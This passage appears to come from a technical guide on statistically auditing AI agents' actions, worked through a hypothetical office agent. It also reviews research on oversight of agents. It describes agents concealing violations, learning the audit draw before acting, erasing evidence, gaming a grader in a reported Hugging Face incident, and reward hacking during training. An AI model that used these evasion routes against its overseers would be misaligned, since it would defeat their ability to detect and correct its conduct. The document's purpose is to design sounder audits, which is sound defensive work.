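Models also differ in how they respond to oversight. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez had AI agents set prices in a repeated market game with two sellers, and tried logging the agents' decisions, asking for one revision, and vetoing prices. The veto brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices down to the competitive level, and revision brought DeepSeek-Chat V3's below it, but GPT-5.4 mini's prices stayed above it under all three.

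The assumption that an agent knows its chance of detection can be wrong, because an agent usually knows only what it can learn from its instructions and surroundings. The agents in the Hugging Face incident, for example, prepared for a check that OpenAI's grader never made. An office agent could just as easily be unaware of a real audit.

A firm that buys its agent from someone else will have difficulty penalizing it. The office agent has no salary the firm can cut, and Sunday's audit does not change the model that made Monday's payments. The firm can withdraw permissions or switch suppliers, but this may affect the supplier more than the agent. Only someone who trains the model can build a penalty into it, by giving a low score to runs in which an audit finds a violation.

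### Gans and Holden's model of concealment

Gans and Holden consider a provider that does control the training. The provider sets the penalty and commits to choosing at random how to check the work. The agent chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action and, if the action is unauthorised, decides how much effort to put into hiding it. Agents of different types gain different amounts from a violation.

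More auditing deters some types of agent but makes the remaining violators hide more. Suppose the penalty is 10 and reviewers recognise 90% of the violations they read. The agent can disguise a violation, which lowers its payoff by 0.2 but reduces the recognition rate to 30%.

| Chance of an audit | Agent that would gain 0.3 | Agent that would gain 1 | Chance of catching the agent that would gain 1 |
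|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Violates openly | Violates openly | 2.7% |
| 5% | Complies | Violates and hides it | 1.5% |

At a 3% audit rate, hiding would reduce the expected penalty by 0.18, which is less than the cost of hiding. At 5%, it reduces the expected penalty by 0.30, which is more than that cost. The provider then audits more but catches a smaller share of the remaining violations. An auditor who saw detected violations fall might wrongly attribute the whole decline to deterrence. In the model, extra concealment can also increase the harm to third parties.

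The model also gives the audit rate needed to deter every type. Each way of committing and hiding a violation has a value, which is the agent's gain, minus what it loses by hiding the violation, divided by the chance that a reviewer would still recognise it. The required audit rate is the largest of these values divided by the penalty. For the agent that would gain 1, the values are 1/0.9, or 1.1, for an open violation and 0.8/0.3, or 2.7, for a hidden one. The provider would therefore have to audit about 27% of actions with a penalty of 10, or 2.7% with a penalty of 100, which is slightly below the current audit rate for the office agent's payments.

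If the agent could erase the evidence completely for 0.2, the calculation would divide by zero, and no penalty or audit rate would deter it. The provider would have to protect the evidence, increase what the agent loses by hiding it, or reduce the gain from a violation. A record the agent can't edit therefore helps deter violations as well as improving the sample.

Larger penalties also fail if the agent can learn the draw before it acts. In a simplified case, a violation is worth 1 to the agent, which spends 0.4 to find out whether it will be audited and violates only when it won't be. It never incurs the penalty, so raising the penalty changes nothing. The agent still profits on average unless the chance of an audit is at least 60%. Gans and Holden find the same kind of minimum audit probability in their full model and point out that rare, severe audits are the most exposed to this problem.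 If the auditor generates the seed after the actions are final, the agent can't learn the draw before acting.

Gans and Holden also examine tasks that have no authorised solution. If stopping earns nothing and the only penalty is losing the task's reward, an unauthorised attempt with no other downside is never worse than stopping. This matches the Hugging Face incident, where most of the tasks the agents discussed were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents expected disqualification at worst, and those that believed they were already disqualified had no reward left to lose. In Gans and Holden's analysis, the evidence of the main violation survived the attempts to alter it, but the penalty was too small, and OpenAI had set the grader in advance, which gave the agents a reason to investigate it. One remedy is to give credit for stopping. For example, the office agent could earn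 credit for reporting that it can't pay an invoice without approval.

These theoretical results come from a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. Gans and Holden assume that the agent correctly perceives its chance of facing each kind of check. They note that a penalty written into the objective may not change which action the agent prefers, and that the agent may give up nothing by hiding if it uses the provider's computing resources to do so.

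### Frequent mild audits and rare severe ones

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested whether a heavier penalty can make up for rarer audits during training. Developers often train a language model to give answers that score well with a *reward model*, an automated scorer that stands in for human preferences. The language model can learn to raise its score without giving better answers, and the researchers call the unearned part of the score *rent*.

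The researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model for 600 steps and audited a random share of its answers. An unaudited answer kept the ordinary reward model's score. An audited answer received the average score of two stronger reward models, minus a penalty if its rent exceeded a set tolerance. The researchers tested three combinations of audit probability and penalty size, each with a product of 1. If only the expected penalty mattered, all three would deter equally well.

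Each setting had three training runs with different seeds. Two judge models from another family then compared the trained model's answers to 300 prompts with those it gave before this training.

| Chance of an audit | Size of the fine | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | None | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | About 70.8% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

The share rose by 3.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the chance of an audit, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 6.5. Most of the improvement came between 2% and 5%. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the effect to training, because a few fined answers dominate each update of the model when fines are rare and very large. This differs from an agent weighing its chances of being audited, and it would not apply to an agent whose training has finished.

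More frequent audits also put more of the better scores into training, which could improve the answers without any deterrence. To check this, the researchers audited 5% of answers without fines. The model won 68.0% of comparisons, so the better scores alone account for about a third of the improvement at that audit rate. They did not repeat the check at 20%, where those scores enter training four times as often.

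The experiment used small models that answered single questions in English, and its lowest audit rate was 2%, four times the 0.5% that the office agent's reviewers can manage. The results support frequent, mild audits as a training method but provide little evidence about how a deployed agent would respond to a weekly sample.

The researchers also tried a predictable rule, auditing every answer for which the ordinary reward model's score exceeded a second model's by more than a fixed amount. Slightly more answers than expected, 3.7%, fell just below the threshold, compared with 0.1% under random audits. The interval for the difference ran from −0.2 to 7.6 percentage points, so chance could explain it. As the model changed, the rule came to select 8.2% of answers instead of the planned 5%, while the random audits stayed at their planned rate.

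## Estimating how often violations occur

Once the reviewers have judged the 500 sampled actions, the auditor uses their findings to estimate how often violations occur among all 100,000. Suppose the reviewers find one violation among the outside messages, two among the payments and five among the permission changes. The sample's violation rate, eight in 500 or 1.6%, is far too high an estimate for the whole log, because the sample included half of all permission changes, where violations were common, but only one in every 311 reads.

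### Weighting each finding

To correct for this, the auditor gives every sampled action a *weight*, which is one divided by its chance of selection. The weight is the number of actions in the log that the sampled action represents.

| Kind of action | Reviewed | Weight | Violations found | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads and searches | 225 of 70,000 | 311.1 | 0 | 0 |
| File edits | 100 of 20,000 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
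| Outside messages | 70 of 8,000 | 114.3 | 1 | 114.3 |
| Payments | 55 of 1,900 | 34.5 | 2 | 69.1 |
| Permission changes | 50 of 100 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 500 of 100,000 | | 8 | 193.4 |

The weighted estimate is about 193 violations, or 0.19% of the log, roughly an eighth of the raw share. Statisticians call this the *Horvitz-Thompson estimator*, after the two who published it in 1952. If yᵢ is 1 when sampled action i is a violation and 0 when it isn't, and πᵢ is its chance of selection, the estimated total is

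T̂ = Σᵢ yᵢ / πᵢ = Σⱼ (Nⱼ / nⱼ) × xⱼ

where xⱼ is the number of violations found in stratum j. The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible draws is the true total. A violation with a 1 in 35 chance of selection appears in one draw out of 35, but counts as 35 violations when it does.

The estimated variance of the total is

V̂ = Σⱼ Nⱼ² × (1 − nⱼ/Nⱼ) × pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / (nⱼ − 1)

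where pⱼ is now the share of violations in the sample from stratum j. The factor 1 − nⱼ/Nⱼ reduces the variance for the part of the stratum that reviewers have already read, and it is zero for a stratum they read in full. For the office agent, the variance is 12,947 for messages, 2,275 for payments and 9 for permission changes. The square root of the sum gives a standard error of 123 violations.

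### Why the usual interval fails

The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which assumes that estimates from repeated samples would follow a bell curve. Here it runs from −49 to 435. The lower limit is impossible because reviewers have already found eight violations.

The one violation found among the 70 sampled messages accounts for 59% of the estimate and 85% of its variance. Even if the estimated rate for messages were right, another sample of 70 would contain no violations about 37% of the time and two or more about 26% of the time. The next table varies only the number of message violations.

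| Message violations found | Estimated total | Standard error | Usual 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 | 48 | −15 to 173 |
| 1 | 193 | 123 | −49 to 435 |
| 2 | 308 | 167 | −19 to 634 |

When a sample misses the message violations, the estimate and its standard error both fall, so the auditor reports a number that is too low and looks more precise. The reads and edits cause a worse problem because the reviewers found no violations in the ones they sampled, so the formula gives them a variance of zero, as if all 90,000 were known to be clean.

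A common alternative is the *bootstrap*, in which a computer draws thousands of new samples from the original one and measures how much the estimate varies. It can't measure the uncertainty for a stratum that had no findings, because every new sample will also contain none. Arawjo (2026) simulated small AI evaluations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found bootstrap intervals too narrow in nearly every setting, and advised against them for samples under 100.

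Relying on the usual interval can also end an audit too early. In *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*, Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues estimate how well a language model's labels match people's. They add one human label at a time and stop when the usual interval extends no more than 5 points either side of the estimate. Their method needed up to 85% fewer human labels than simple random sampling. But on a log where violations are rare, the same stopping rule could end the audit almost at once, because the interval has zero width if the first labels include no violations.

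### Intervals that work with few findings

For one stratum, the auditor can use the *Clopper-Pearson* interval, often called the exact interval. A 95% interval excludes any violation rate that would produce at least as many violations as the auditor found, or at most as many, less than 2.5% of the time. One violation in 70 sampled messages gives an interval from 0.04% to 7.7%, or about 3 to 616 violations among the 8,000 messages. Two violations in 55 sampled payments give about 8 to 238 among the 1,900 payments.

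Clopper-Pearson treats the stratum as very large. The reviewers have read half of the 100 permission changes, so the auditor can make the same calculation with the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws from a small group without replacement. The interval is then 5 to 18 violations, compared with 3 to 22 under Clopper-Pearson.

Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval, which is narrower, for yes-or-no results in small samples. It performs well on average but can miss the true rate too often when violations are very rare. For the messages, the Wilson interval's lower limit is 0.25%. If the true rate were just below that, about 16% of samples would contain at least one violation, and all of their intervals would exclude the true rate. The exact interval is wider, but it misses the true rate at most 5% of the time.

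The total is harder because its uncertainty comes from all five strata at once. The auditor could calculate a 99% exact interval for each stratum and add up the limits. The result is valid at 95%, but it runs from about 10 to 3,800 violations, because it assumes the worst in every stratum simultaneously. A computer search gives a tighter range:

1. Choose a possible total, such as 1,000 violations.
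2. Go through the ways of dividing that total among the five strata, allowing for the eight violations already found.
3. For each division, calculate the chance of an estimate of 193 or lower, and the chance of one of 193 or higher.
4. Exclude the total if one of these chances is below 2.5% for every possible division.

For the office agent, this gives a range of about 14 to 1,200 violations, or 0.01% to 1.2% of the log. The upper limit comes mostly from the reads, because finding no violations in 225 reviewed reads is compatible with more than 1,000 violations among 70,000. The auditor should report this range with the estimate of 0.19%, because the estimate alone would make the audit look far more precise than it was.

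### A published review with weights

Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, used weights to check an automatic scorer. They were testing whether AI models remember published solutions to SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming tasks. They asked two models to reconstruct the key change for 42 of its tasks and 42 similar tasks from the same software projects. The scorer counted an answer as a reproduction if it contained an exact, distinctive line from the accepted solution. It counted only 3 of the 168 answers as reproductions.

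Two of the researchers then read every answer that looked like a possible reproduction, plus 20 of the remaining answers for each model, drawn at random with the recorded seed 2026.

| Group of answers | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-4.1 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 1 |
| Near match only | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 1 |
| Highest overlap among the rest | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 1 |
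| Random draw from the remainder | 20 of 61 | 20 of 64 | 3.05 and 3.20 |

For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the readers agreed on two real reproductions. The scorer had missed both, and the two matches it reported were false. For GPT-4.1, the scorer had caught one of the three real reproductions in the sample, but the weighted share is only 0.19. That would result if one of the two missed answers came from the random draw and counted 3.2 times, since 1/(1 + 1 + 3.2) ≈ 0.19. As with the office agent's messages, one heavily weighted answer changed the result considerably.

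The unweighted exact 95% intervals run from 0 to 0.84 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 0.01 to 0.91 for GPT-4.1. They are so wide that they give almost no information about what share of reproductions the scorer catches. Yang and colleagues had decided to rely on the scorer only if the review showed that it worked, so they left two of their three hypotheses unresolved. Without the review, 3 in 168 would have looked like evidence that models rarely reproduce solutions.

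The readers didn't know which answers came from SWE-bench tasks, but they did know which ones the scorer had matched. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased the readers towards agreeing with the scorer. An auditor can avoid this bias by mixing the selected actions and hiding their strata from the readers, as far as the content allows.

### Actions from the same session

The calculations for the office agent assume that the computer drew each action separately within its stratum, not in groups from the same sessions. An agent that misunderstands a rule early in a session may break it in every later step, so ten such violations provide much less evidence about the violation rate than ten from separate sessions.

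The *design effect* measures how much precision the auditor loses by reading actions in such groups. It is the variance of the estimate divided by the variance from the same number of separately drawn actions. For sessions that each contribute m actions,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

where r is the correlation between actions in the same session. It is 0 if they are no more alike than actions from different sessions and 1 if they are all the same. With rare violations, an r of 0.5 means that if one action in a session is a violation, another action from that session has about a 50% chance of being one too.

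Suppose the reviewers read 500 actions as 50 sessions of ten, and r, the correlation between actions in the same session, is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 500 actions give as much information as about 91 independent ones. If they read ten sessions of 50 actions, the design effect rises to 25.5, and the 500 actions give as much information as about 20 independent ones.

A published test of customer-service agents shows a design effect of similar size. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran agents on 90 airline and retail tasks, 24 times each, for 2,160 episodes. A language model judging the transcripts agreed with the benchmark's own scoring in 56.2% of episodes. The 95% interval, which accounts for the repeated tasks, runs from 49.6% to 62.7%. It would have been about a third as wide if the episodes had been independent. That implies a design effect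 of roughly 10, so the 2,160 episodes gave an estimate about as precise as 220 independent ones would have.

The stratified sample of single actions doesn't need this correction to estimate this week's total, even if some of the selected actions come from the same session. It would need one if the firm used the result to predict later weeks, because a few unusual sessions might not recur.

### False flags and missed violations

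Reviewers make two kinds of mistake. Their *sensitivity* is the share of violations they recognise, and their *specificity* is the share of harmless actions they correctly pass. If the true violation rate is θ, they flag a share

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Suppose 0.2% of actions are violations, and a reviewer has 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity. The reviewer correctly flags 0.16% of all actions and wrongly flags 0.998%, for a total of about 1.2%. About 86% of the flags are therefore false.

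The *Rogan-Gladen correction* solves the same equation for the true rate:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here it gives (0.01158 + 0.99 − 1) / 0.79 = 0.2%. But the result depends heavily on the specificity. If the auditor assumed a specificity of 99.5% instead of 99%, the corrected rate would be 0.83%, about four times the true rate. If they assumed 98.8%, it would be negative. To measure a specificity of 99% to within 0.2 points, the auditor would have to test the reviewer on about 9,500 harmless actions.

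Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, describes another way the correction can fail. The correction's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. As the denominator approaches zero, small errors in the measured rates become large errors in the corrected rate. The denominator can also depend on whose work is being judged. When Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions, the denominator was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. An auditor therefore can't safely take a judge's error rates from one agent's work and apply them to another's.

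When violations are rare, rechecking every flag is simpler. In the office agent's log, wrongly flagging 1% of harmless actions would add about 1,000 false violations to the weighted estimate on average, and a single false flag among the sampled reads would add 311. Rechecking eight flags takes about 40 minutes. Once the false flags are removed, the estimate only needs correcting for missed violations. If reviewers recognise 80% of violations in every stratum, the corrected estimate is 193 / 0.8, or about 242.

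### How well people and models judge agents

People agree more when the rule is specific. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), two people judged 216 invented agent records against a safety criterion written for each case and disagreed on six. A language model gave the same verdict as they did on 202 of the 210 records they agreed on. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), graduate students judged whether agents had completed tasks on a phone, and pairs of them agreed 88.4% of the time.

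It is hard to judge whether an agent stayed within its assignment. *ScopeBench* (2026) reports that five people were unanimous on only 68 of 100 agent runs. A language-model judge agreed with them on 67 of those 68. But it cleared only 17 of the 26 runs that most of the five considered acceptable, a specificity of 65.4%. At least one person had also flagged eight of the nine runs it wrongly flagged, so much of the apparent error reflects an unclear boundary between acceptable runs and violations.

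Im's study is the closest to a sampled audit of an office agent, because the agents had to follow a written company policy. Two people independently labelled 120 episodes and agreed on policy compliance in 65% of them. After they met to clarify the criterion and judged compliance again, agreement rose to 74%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was still 0.306. It was low because both people had labelled most episodes compliant, so random labels in the same proportions would have matched about 63% of the time.

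The language-model judge was consistent but missed the most serious errors. It gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of episodes, but passed all 11 episodes where the agent had changed a customer's data against the policy. With the full transcript, it still passed 10. A stronger model passed six. When that model also had the policy, it caught all 11 but failed most of the episodes that people considered correct. A simple program also caught all 11 by checking whether each task called for a change and whether one occurred, though it needed the right answer for each task. If the office firm can turn part of a rule into such a check, it should probably do so before using a model.

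Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, used two language models to search agent transcripts for four kinds of flaw in the tests. They oversampled flagged transcripts for human review and corrected for this with Horvitz-Thompson weights. Sensitivity ranged from 17% to 93% and specificity from 84% to 97%, depending on the model and the flaw. The reviewers could see the models' output while grading, so these figures may be too high. Even with 97% specificity, a monitor reading the office agent's log would raise about 3,000 false flags.

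### Double review

Having two people judge each action independently, as in the EvoCowork audit, reduces the number of missed violations. If each person recognises 80% of violations and their misses are statistically independent, the pair misses 4%. In practice they will probably miss more, because a well-hidden violation is hard for both to see.

The overlap between the two reviewers' findings gives a rough estimate of how many violations both missed. Suppose each reviewer finds eight violations, and six are the same. Together they have found ten. Each has found six of the other's eight, which suggests a sensitivity of 75% and a true count of about 10.7 in the sample. If both tend to miss the same violations, the true count is higher than this estimate.

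Reading everything twice would halve the number of actions the firm can review. Whole sessions take even longer to review. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) reports that people needed 8 to 12 minutes to review one agent run. A faster plan is to reread every flagged action and a random sample of the actions the first reviewer passed. The second readings of passed actions show how many violations the first reviewer misses. The second reviewer shouldn't know the first verdict.

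Settling a disagreement between reviewers doesn't make the rule any clearer. Im's two labellers disagreed on at least one question in 62 of the 120 episodes, and they kept their original labels alongside the agreed ones. An auditor who does the same can report how much the estimate depends on whose verdicts are used. If the office agent's two reviewers disagreed only about the message violation, the estimate would be 79 under one reviewer's verdicts and 193 under the other's.

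### Correcting a monitor with human labels

A monitor can score the whole log, but its mistakes bias the result. People are usually more accurate but can label only a small sample. *Prediction-powered inference* combines the two by using the human sample to measure the monitor's average error and subtracting that error from its result for the whole log:

estimated rate = monitor's rate on the whole log − average of (monitor's label − human label) in the sample

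If the rule that every ledger correction must carry a note applied to all 20,000 file edits, the monitor might flag 9.2% of them. People then label a random sample of 500 edits and find 50 violations, or 10%. The monitor caught 40 of those and wrongly flagged five other edits, so it flagged 9% of the sample. That is 1 percentage point too low, and adding the difference to 9.2% gives a corrected estimate of 10.2%.

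The standard error is about 0.8 points, compared with 1.3 for the human labels alone. Without the monitor, the firm would need about 1,500 human labels to get the same precision. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this method is also more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples.

The gain can disappear when violations are rare. Suppose a monitor with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity scores a log in which 0.2% of actions are violations. Most of the differences between its labels and the human labels are false flags, which add more variation than the few real violations do. With 500 human labels, the standard error would be about 0.45 percentage points with the monitor and 0.20 without it.

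A refinement called PPI++ avoids most of this loss by giving the monitor less influence when it predicts the human labels poorly. In this example, it would make an estimate from 500 human labels about as precise as one from 560 without the monitor. As a rule of thumb, Arawjo suggests using a monitor if the squared correlation between its labels and the human ones is at least 0.4, and not using it if the value is below 0.2. Here the value is about 0.11, but it would be about 0.69 for the same monitor if 10% of actions were violations.

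The correction also needs several assumptions to hold:

- Chance must decide which actions people label. In a stratified sample, the auditor applies the weights to the differences between the monitor's labels and the human ones.
- The human labels must be right, because the method treats every disagreement as the monitor's mistake.
- The auditor must not tune the monitor on the same labels that measure its error, or it will look more accurate than it is.
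- The human sample must be large enough. Arawjo's software refuses to report results with fewer than 15 human labels, but for rare violations even several hundred may contain too few to show what the monitor misses.

Choosing which actions to review next based on earlier findings also causes problems for the estimate. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most of these methods assume a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier results. If the reviewers find a bad payment and then read every other payment to that supplier, the extra readings may be useful, but the auditor should leave them out of this calculation unless the method allows for them.

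The correction is needed even when the monitor and people agree closely. In Arawjo's simulations of ratings on a five-point scale, uncorrected scores showed false differences most often when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on several standard measures, a range that researchers often call "almost perfect".

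## What a sample can show about rare violations

Suppose none of the eight violations the office agent's reviewers found was serious. Before the draw, the firm listed what it would count as serious: reading an employee's medical file, sending customer data outside the firm, paying a supplier that doesn't exist, or opening the payroll folder to an outsider. The firm wants to report that the agent did none of these things that week. The sample supports only a much weaker claim, but the auditor can calculate how much weaker it is.

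### The chance of drawing a violation

Assume for now that reviewers recognise every violation they read. If a share p of a very large log consists of violations, a randomly chosen action is harmless with probability 1 − p, and n such actions are all harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. So

detection probability = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The formula treats every draw as if the earlier ones had left the log unchanged. That is nearly true when the sample is a tiny part of the log, but in a smaller frame each harmless action drawn leaves fewer harmless ones behind. If D of the N actions are violations, the first draw is harmless with probability (N − D)/N, the second with probability (N − D − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. Multiplying n of these fractions gives the hypergeometric version:

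detection probability = 1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n actions from N. If the log contains a single violation, the formula reduces to n/N, so an auditor must read 95% of the log to have a 95% chance of drawing it.

The table applies both formulas to an equal-chance sample. The hours are for the log of 100,000 actions, at five minutes per action.

| Violation rate | Violations in 100,000 actions | Chance that 500 reviews include one | Reviews for a 95% chance, very large log | Reviews for a 95% chance, log of 100,000 | Hours |
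|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 99.3% | 299 | 298 | 25 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 39% | 2,995 | 2,950 | 246 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 4.9% | 29,956 | About 25,900 | About 2,160 |
| 0.001% | 1 | 0.5% | 299,572 | 95,000 | 7,917 |

Each tenfold drop in the violation rate requires about ten times as many reviews, until the required sample approaches the size of the log. One reviewer working for a week will almost certainly find a kind of violation that makes up 1% of the log. The firm would need six reviewers for violations at 0.1%, and 54 for violations at 0.01%. In the last row, the formula for a very large log gives a sample three times the size of the actual log, so the finite version matters for small frames.

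### The rule of three

The same formula shows what an auditor can conclude from a sample with no violations. The auditor looks for the highest violation rate at which a clean sample would still occur at least 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If reviewers check 500 actions, each with an equal chance of selection, and find no violations, the result is consistent with a violation rate of up to about 3/500, or 0.6%, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this approximation the *rule of three*. For a log of 100,000 actions, the exact calculation gives an upper limit of 595 violations in the whole log.

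The 95% confidence level means that if the log contained more than 595 violations, fewer than 5% of possible samples would contain none. It isn't the probability that the log contains 595 or fewer. An auditor who wants a stricter standard can use 99% confidence, which replaces the 3 with 4.6 and raises the upper limit on the violation rate to about 0.9%.

The rule holds only when the sample contains no violations. If reviewers find one, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and if they find two, to about 6.3/n. The exact intervals for the overall violation rate allow for error in both directions, so for a sample with no violations their upper limit is a little higher than the rule's, at 3.7/n.

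### Where a minimum per stratum helps

The office agent's auditor drew at least 50 actions from each stratum, so not every action had the same chance of being selected. A clean result therefore means something different for each kind of action.

| Kind of action | Reviewed | Most serious violations compatible with finding none | Chance of drawing at least one if there are two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads and searches | 225 of 70,000 | 924 | 0.6% |
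| File edits | 100 of 20,000 | 588 | 1.0% |
| Outside messages | 70 of 8,000 | 333 | 1.7% |
| Payments | 55 of 1,900 | 99 | 5.7% |
| Permission changes | 50 of 100 | 4 | 75% |

An equal-chance sample of 500 would have about a 1% chance of including at least one of two violations, wherever they were in the log. The minimum raises that chance to 75% for permission changes and lowers it to 0.6% for reads. It also weakens the conclusion about the whole log by raising the limit from 595 serious violations to 924, because a clean sample is most likely if all of them are among the reads, where reviewers looked at the smallest share.

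A minimum therefore helps to find rare violations only when they are in a small stratum that the auditor named before the draw. The 1,900 payments are already too many for a minimum to help. If two of them were fraudulent, the auditor would need to review about 950 payments, which would take 79 hours, to have a 75% chance of drawing at least one of the two.

The firm may be able to narrow the stratum instead. Fraud through an invented supplier has to start with a payment to a supplier the firm has never paid before. If the agent made 60 such payments in the week, reviewers could read them all in five hours and find every invented supplier they were able to recognise. This works because the firm knows in advance where that kind of fraud must appear. It doesn't know which of the 70,000 reads and searches might have opened a medical file, unless the file store's own access records show this.

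### Violations that reviewers miss

If a share p of actions are violations and reviewers recognise a share s of the violations they read, each sampled action produces a finding with probability sp. The chance of at least one finding in n reviews is then 1 − (1 − sp)ⁿ, and the rule of three's upper bound on the violation rate becomes 3/(sn). If reviewers recognise 60% of violations, 500 reviews without a finding are compatible with violation rates up to 1%. A 95% chance of finding a violation at a true rate of 1% then takes 498 reviews, compared with 299 if reviewers recognise every violation.

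The effect is just as large in a small stratum when reviewers catch only 60% of the violations they read. The chance of finding at least one of two serious permission changes falls from 75% to 51%, and the largest number of violations compatible with 50 clean reviews rises from four to eight. Even if the reviewers read all 100 permission changes, they would miss both violations 16% of the time. If the whole log contains a single violation, they have at most a 60% chance of finding it, however much they read, so at some point the firm gains more by training its reviewers than by enlarging the sample.

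### Pooling several weeks

An auditor can get a tighter upper limit on the rate of serious violations by combining reviews from many weeks. If 52 weeks of 500 equal-chance reviews each, or 26,000 in total, turn up no serious violations, the upper limit falls from 0.6% to about 0.012%. This lowers the limit from nearly 600 violations a week to an average of 12.

But pooling doesn't lower the limit on the total number of violations. A year's log contains 5.2 million actions, and 0.012% of them is again about 600. The auditor has read the same share of the log as before, so about the same number of violations could be in the unread part. Pooling therefore gives a firm a better estimate of how often the agent fails, but barely helps it find out whether the agent has ever failed.

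For the same reason, waiting for a very rare problem to turn up in the sample is slow. If the agent commits one serious violation every week, a weekly sample of 500 items, each equally likely to be picked, has a 0.5% chance of including it. The chance of having found at least one violation is 23% after a year and 95% after eleven and a half years.

The pooled limit applies to the average rate over all the weeks. If the provider replaced the model last Tuesday, 51 clean weeks with the old model are poor evidence about the new one. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a judgment that went out of date in this way. AISI let agents use the open internet during cybersecurity tests. It had considered the risk acceptable with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as the models' abilities grew.

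The auditor also has to choose the starting week in advance, because an auditor who restarts the count after each violation will always have a clean run to report, however often the agent fails.

### How many violations should trigger action

An upper limit describes the log, but the firm also needs a rule for deciding what to do, such as "if the sample of 500 contains three or more violations, review further". Factory inspectors judge such rules by their *operating characteristic curve*, which shows the chance that a batch passes at each possible defect rate. The table gives points on three such curves, assuming an equal-chance sample of 500 and reviewers who recognise every violation.

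| True violation rate | Log passes if one violation triggers action | Log passes if three do | Log passes if six do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 95% | Almost always | Almost always |
| 0.1% | 61% | 99% | Almost always |
| 0.5% | 8% | 54% | 96% |
| 1% | 0.7% | 12% | 62% |
| 2% | Under 0.1% | 0.3% | 7% |

Suppose every ledger correction must carry a note, and the firm accepts failures in 0.1% of actions but wants to act if the rate reaches 1%. With a weekly sample of 500 actions, a trigger of one violation would cause a needless review in 39% of weeks when the rate was 0.1%. With a trigger of six, a log with a 1% rate would pass most of the time. A trigger of three is a reasonable compromise if the sample is increased to 628 actions. A log with a 1% rate would then pass about 5% of the time, and a log with a 0.1% rate would be reviewed needlessly less than 3% of the time.

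The firm tolerates no serious violations, so finding one in the sample has to be enough to fail the log. Even under that rule, a log with ten serious violations passes 95% of the time. The threshold can't be lower than one, so the firm can improve its chance of catching serious violations only by reading more of the log or by sampling more from the parts where they are most likely.

The rule should also specify the action it triggers. A full review of the week's log would take 8,333 hours, and a firm that promised one would probably find a reason not to do it. Reading the rest of a small stratum is manageable, as with the 50 unread permission changes. For a bad payment, the firm could have reviewers read the whole session and every payment to the same supplier, and require approval for all new payments until they finish. Choosing the action before the draw stops the firm from playing down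 a violation after reviewers find it.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a decision rule of this kind for companies that develop advanced AI. The audits would test whether the people responsible for AI-written research and code understand it. An independent auditor would select a contribution, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and question the people responsible for it in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. Those people could use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to answer the questions. The auditor would then grade the contribution as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure.

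Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many randomly selected audits would give a certain chance of at least one failure.

| Share of contributions that would fail | 50% chance | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 audits | 45 audits | 90 audits |
| 10% | 7 audits | 22 audits | 44 audits |
| 25% | 3 audits | 9 audits | 17 audits |

These numbers come from the same formula as the office agent's. They are small because the proposal is aimed at a widespread loss of understanding, and a problem that affects a quarter of contributions is easy to find. If only 1% of contributions would fail an audit, it would take 459 audits to have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. At low failure rates, Bodkin and colleagues would rely more on warning signs to choose what to audit.

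The calculation holds only for audits selected at random. Under the proposal, auditors can normally drop a contribution if their preparation suggests that people understand it or that the risk is low, but they must audit any contribution selected at random. Bodkin and colleagues also assume that failures are independent, but the calculation doesn't need that assumption when single contributions are drawn at random from a complete list.

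After a failure, the company would have to pause any release that depends on the contribution until the people responsible could show that they understood it. Repeated failures would lead to heavier measures, including suspending the unit's right to release anything and withdrawing releases already made. Raising the consequences in steps makes sense statistically because one failure is weak evidence of a general decline. If 2% of contributions would fail even in a well-run company, 17 audits a quarter would still turn up at least one failure in 29% of quarters. A single failure is still a good reason to fix the contribution concerned.

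### When the audit comes too late

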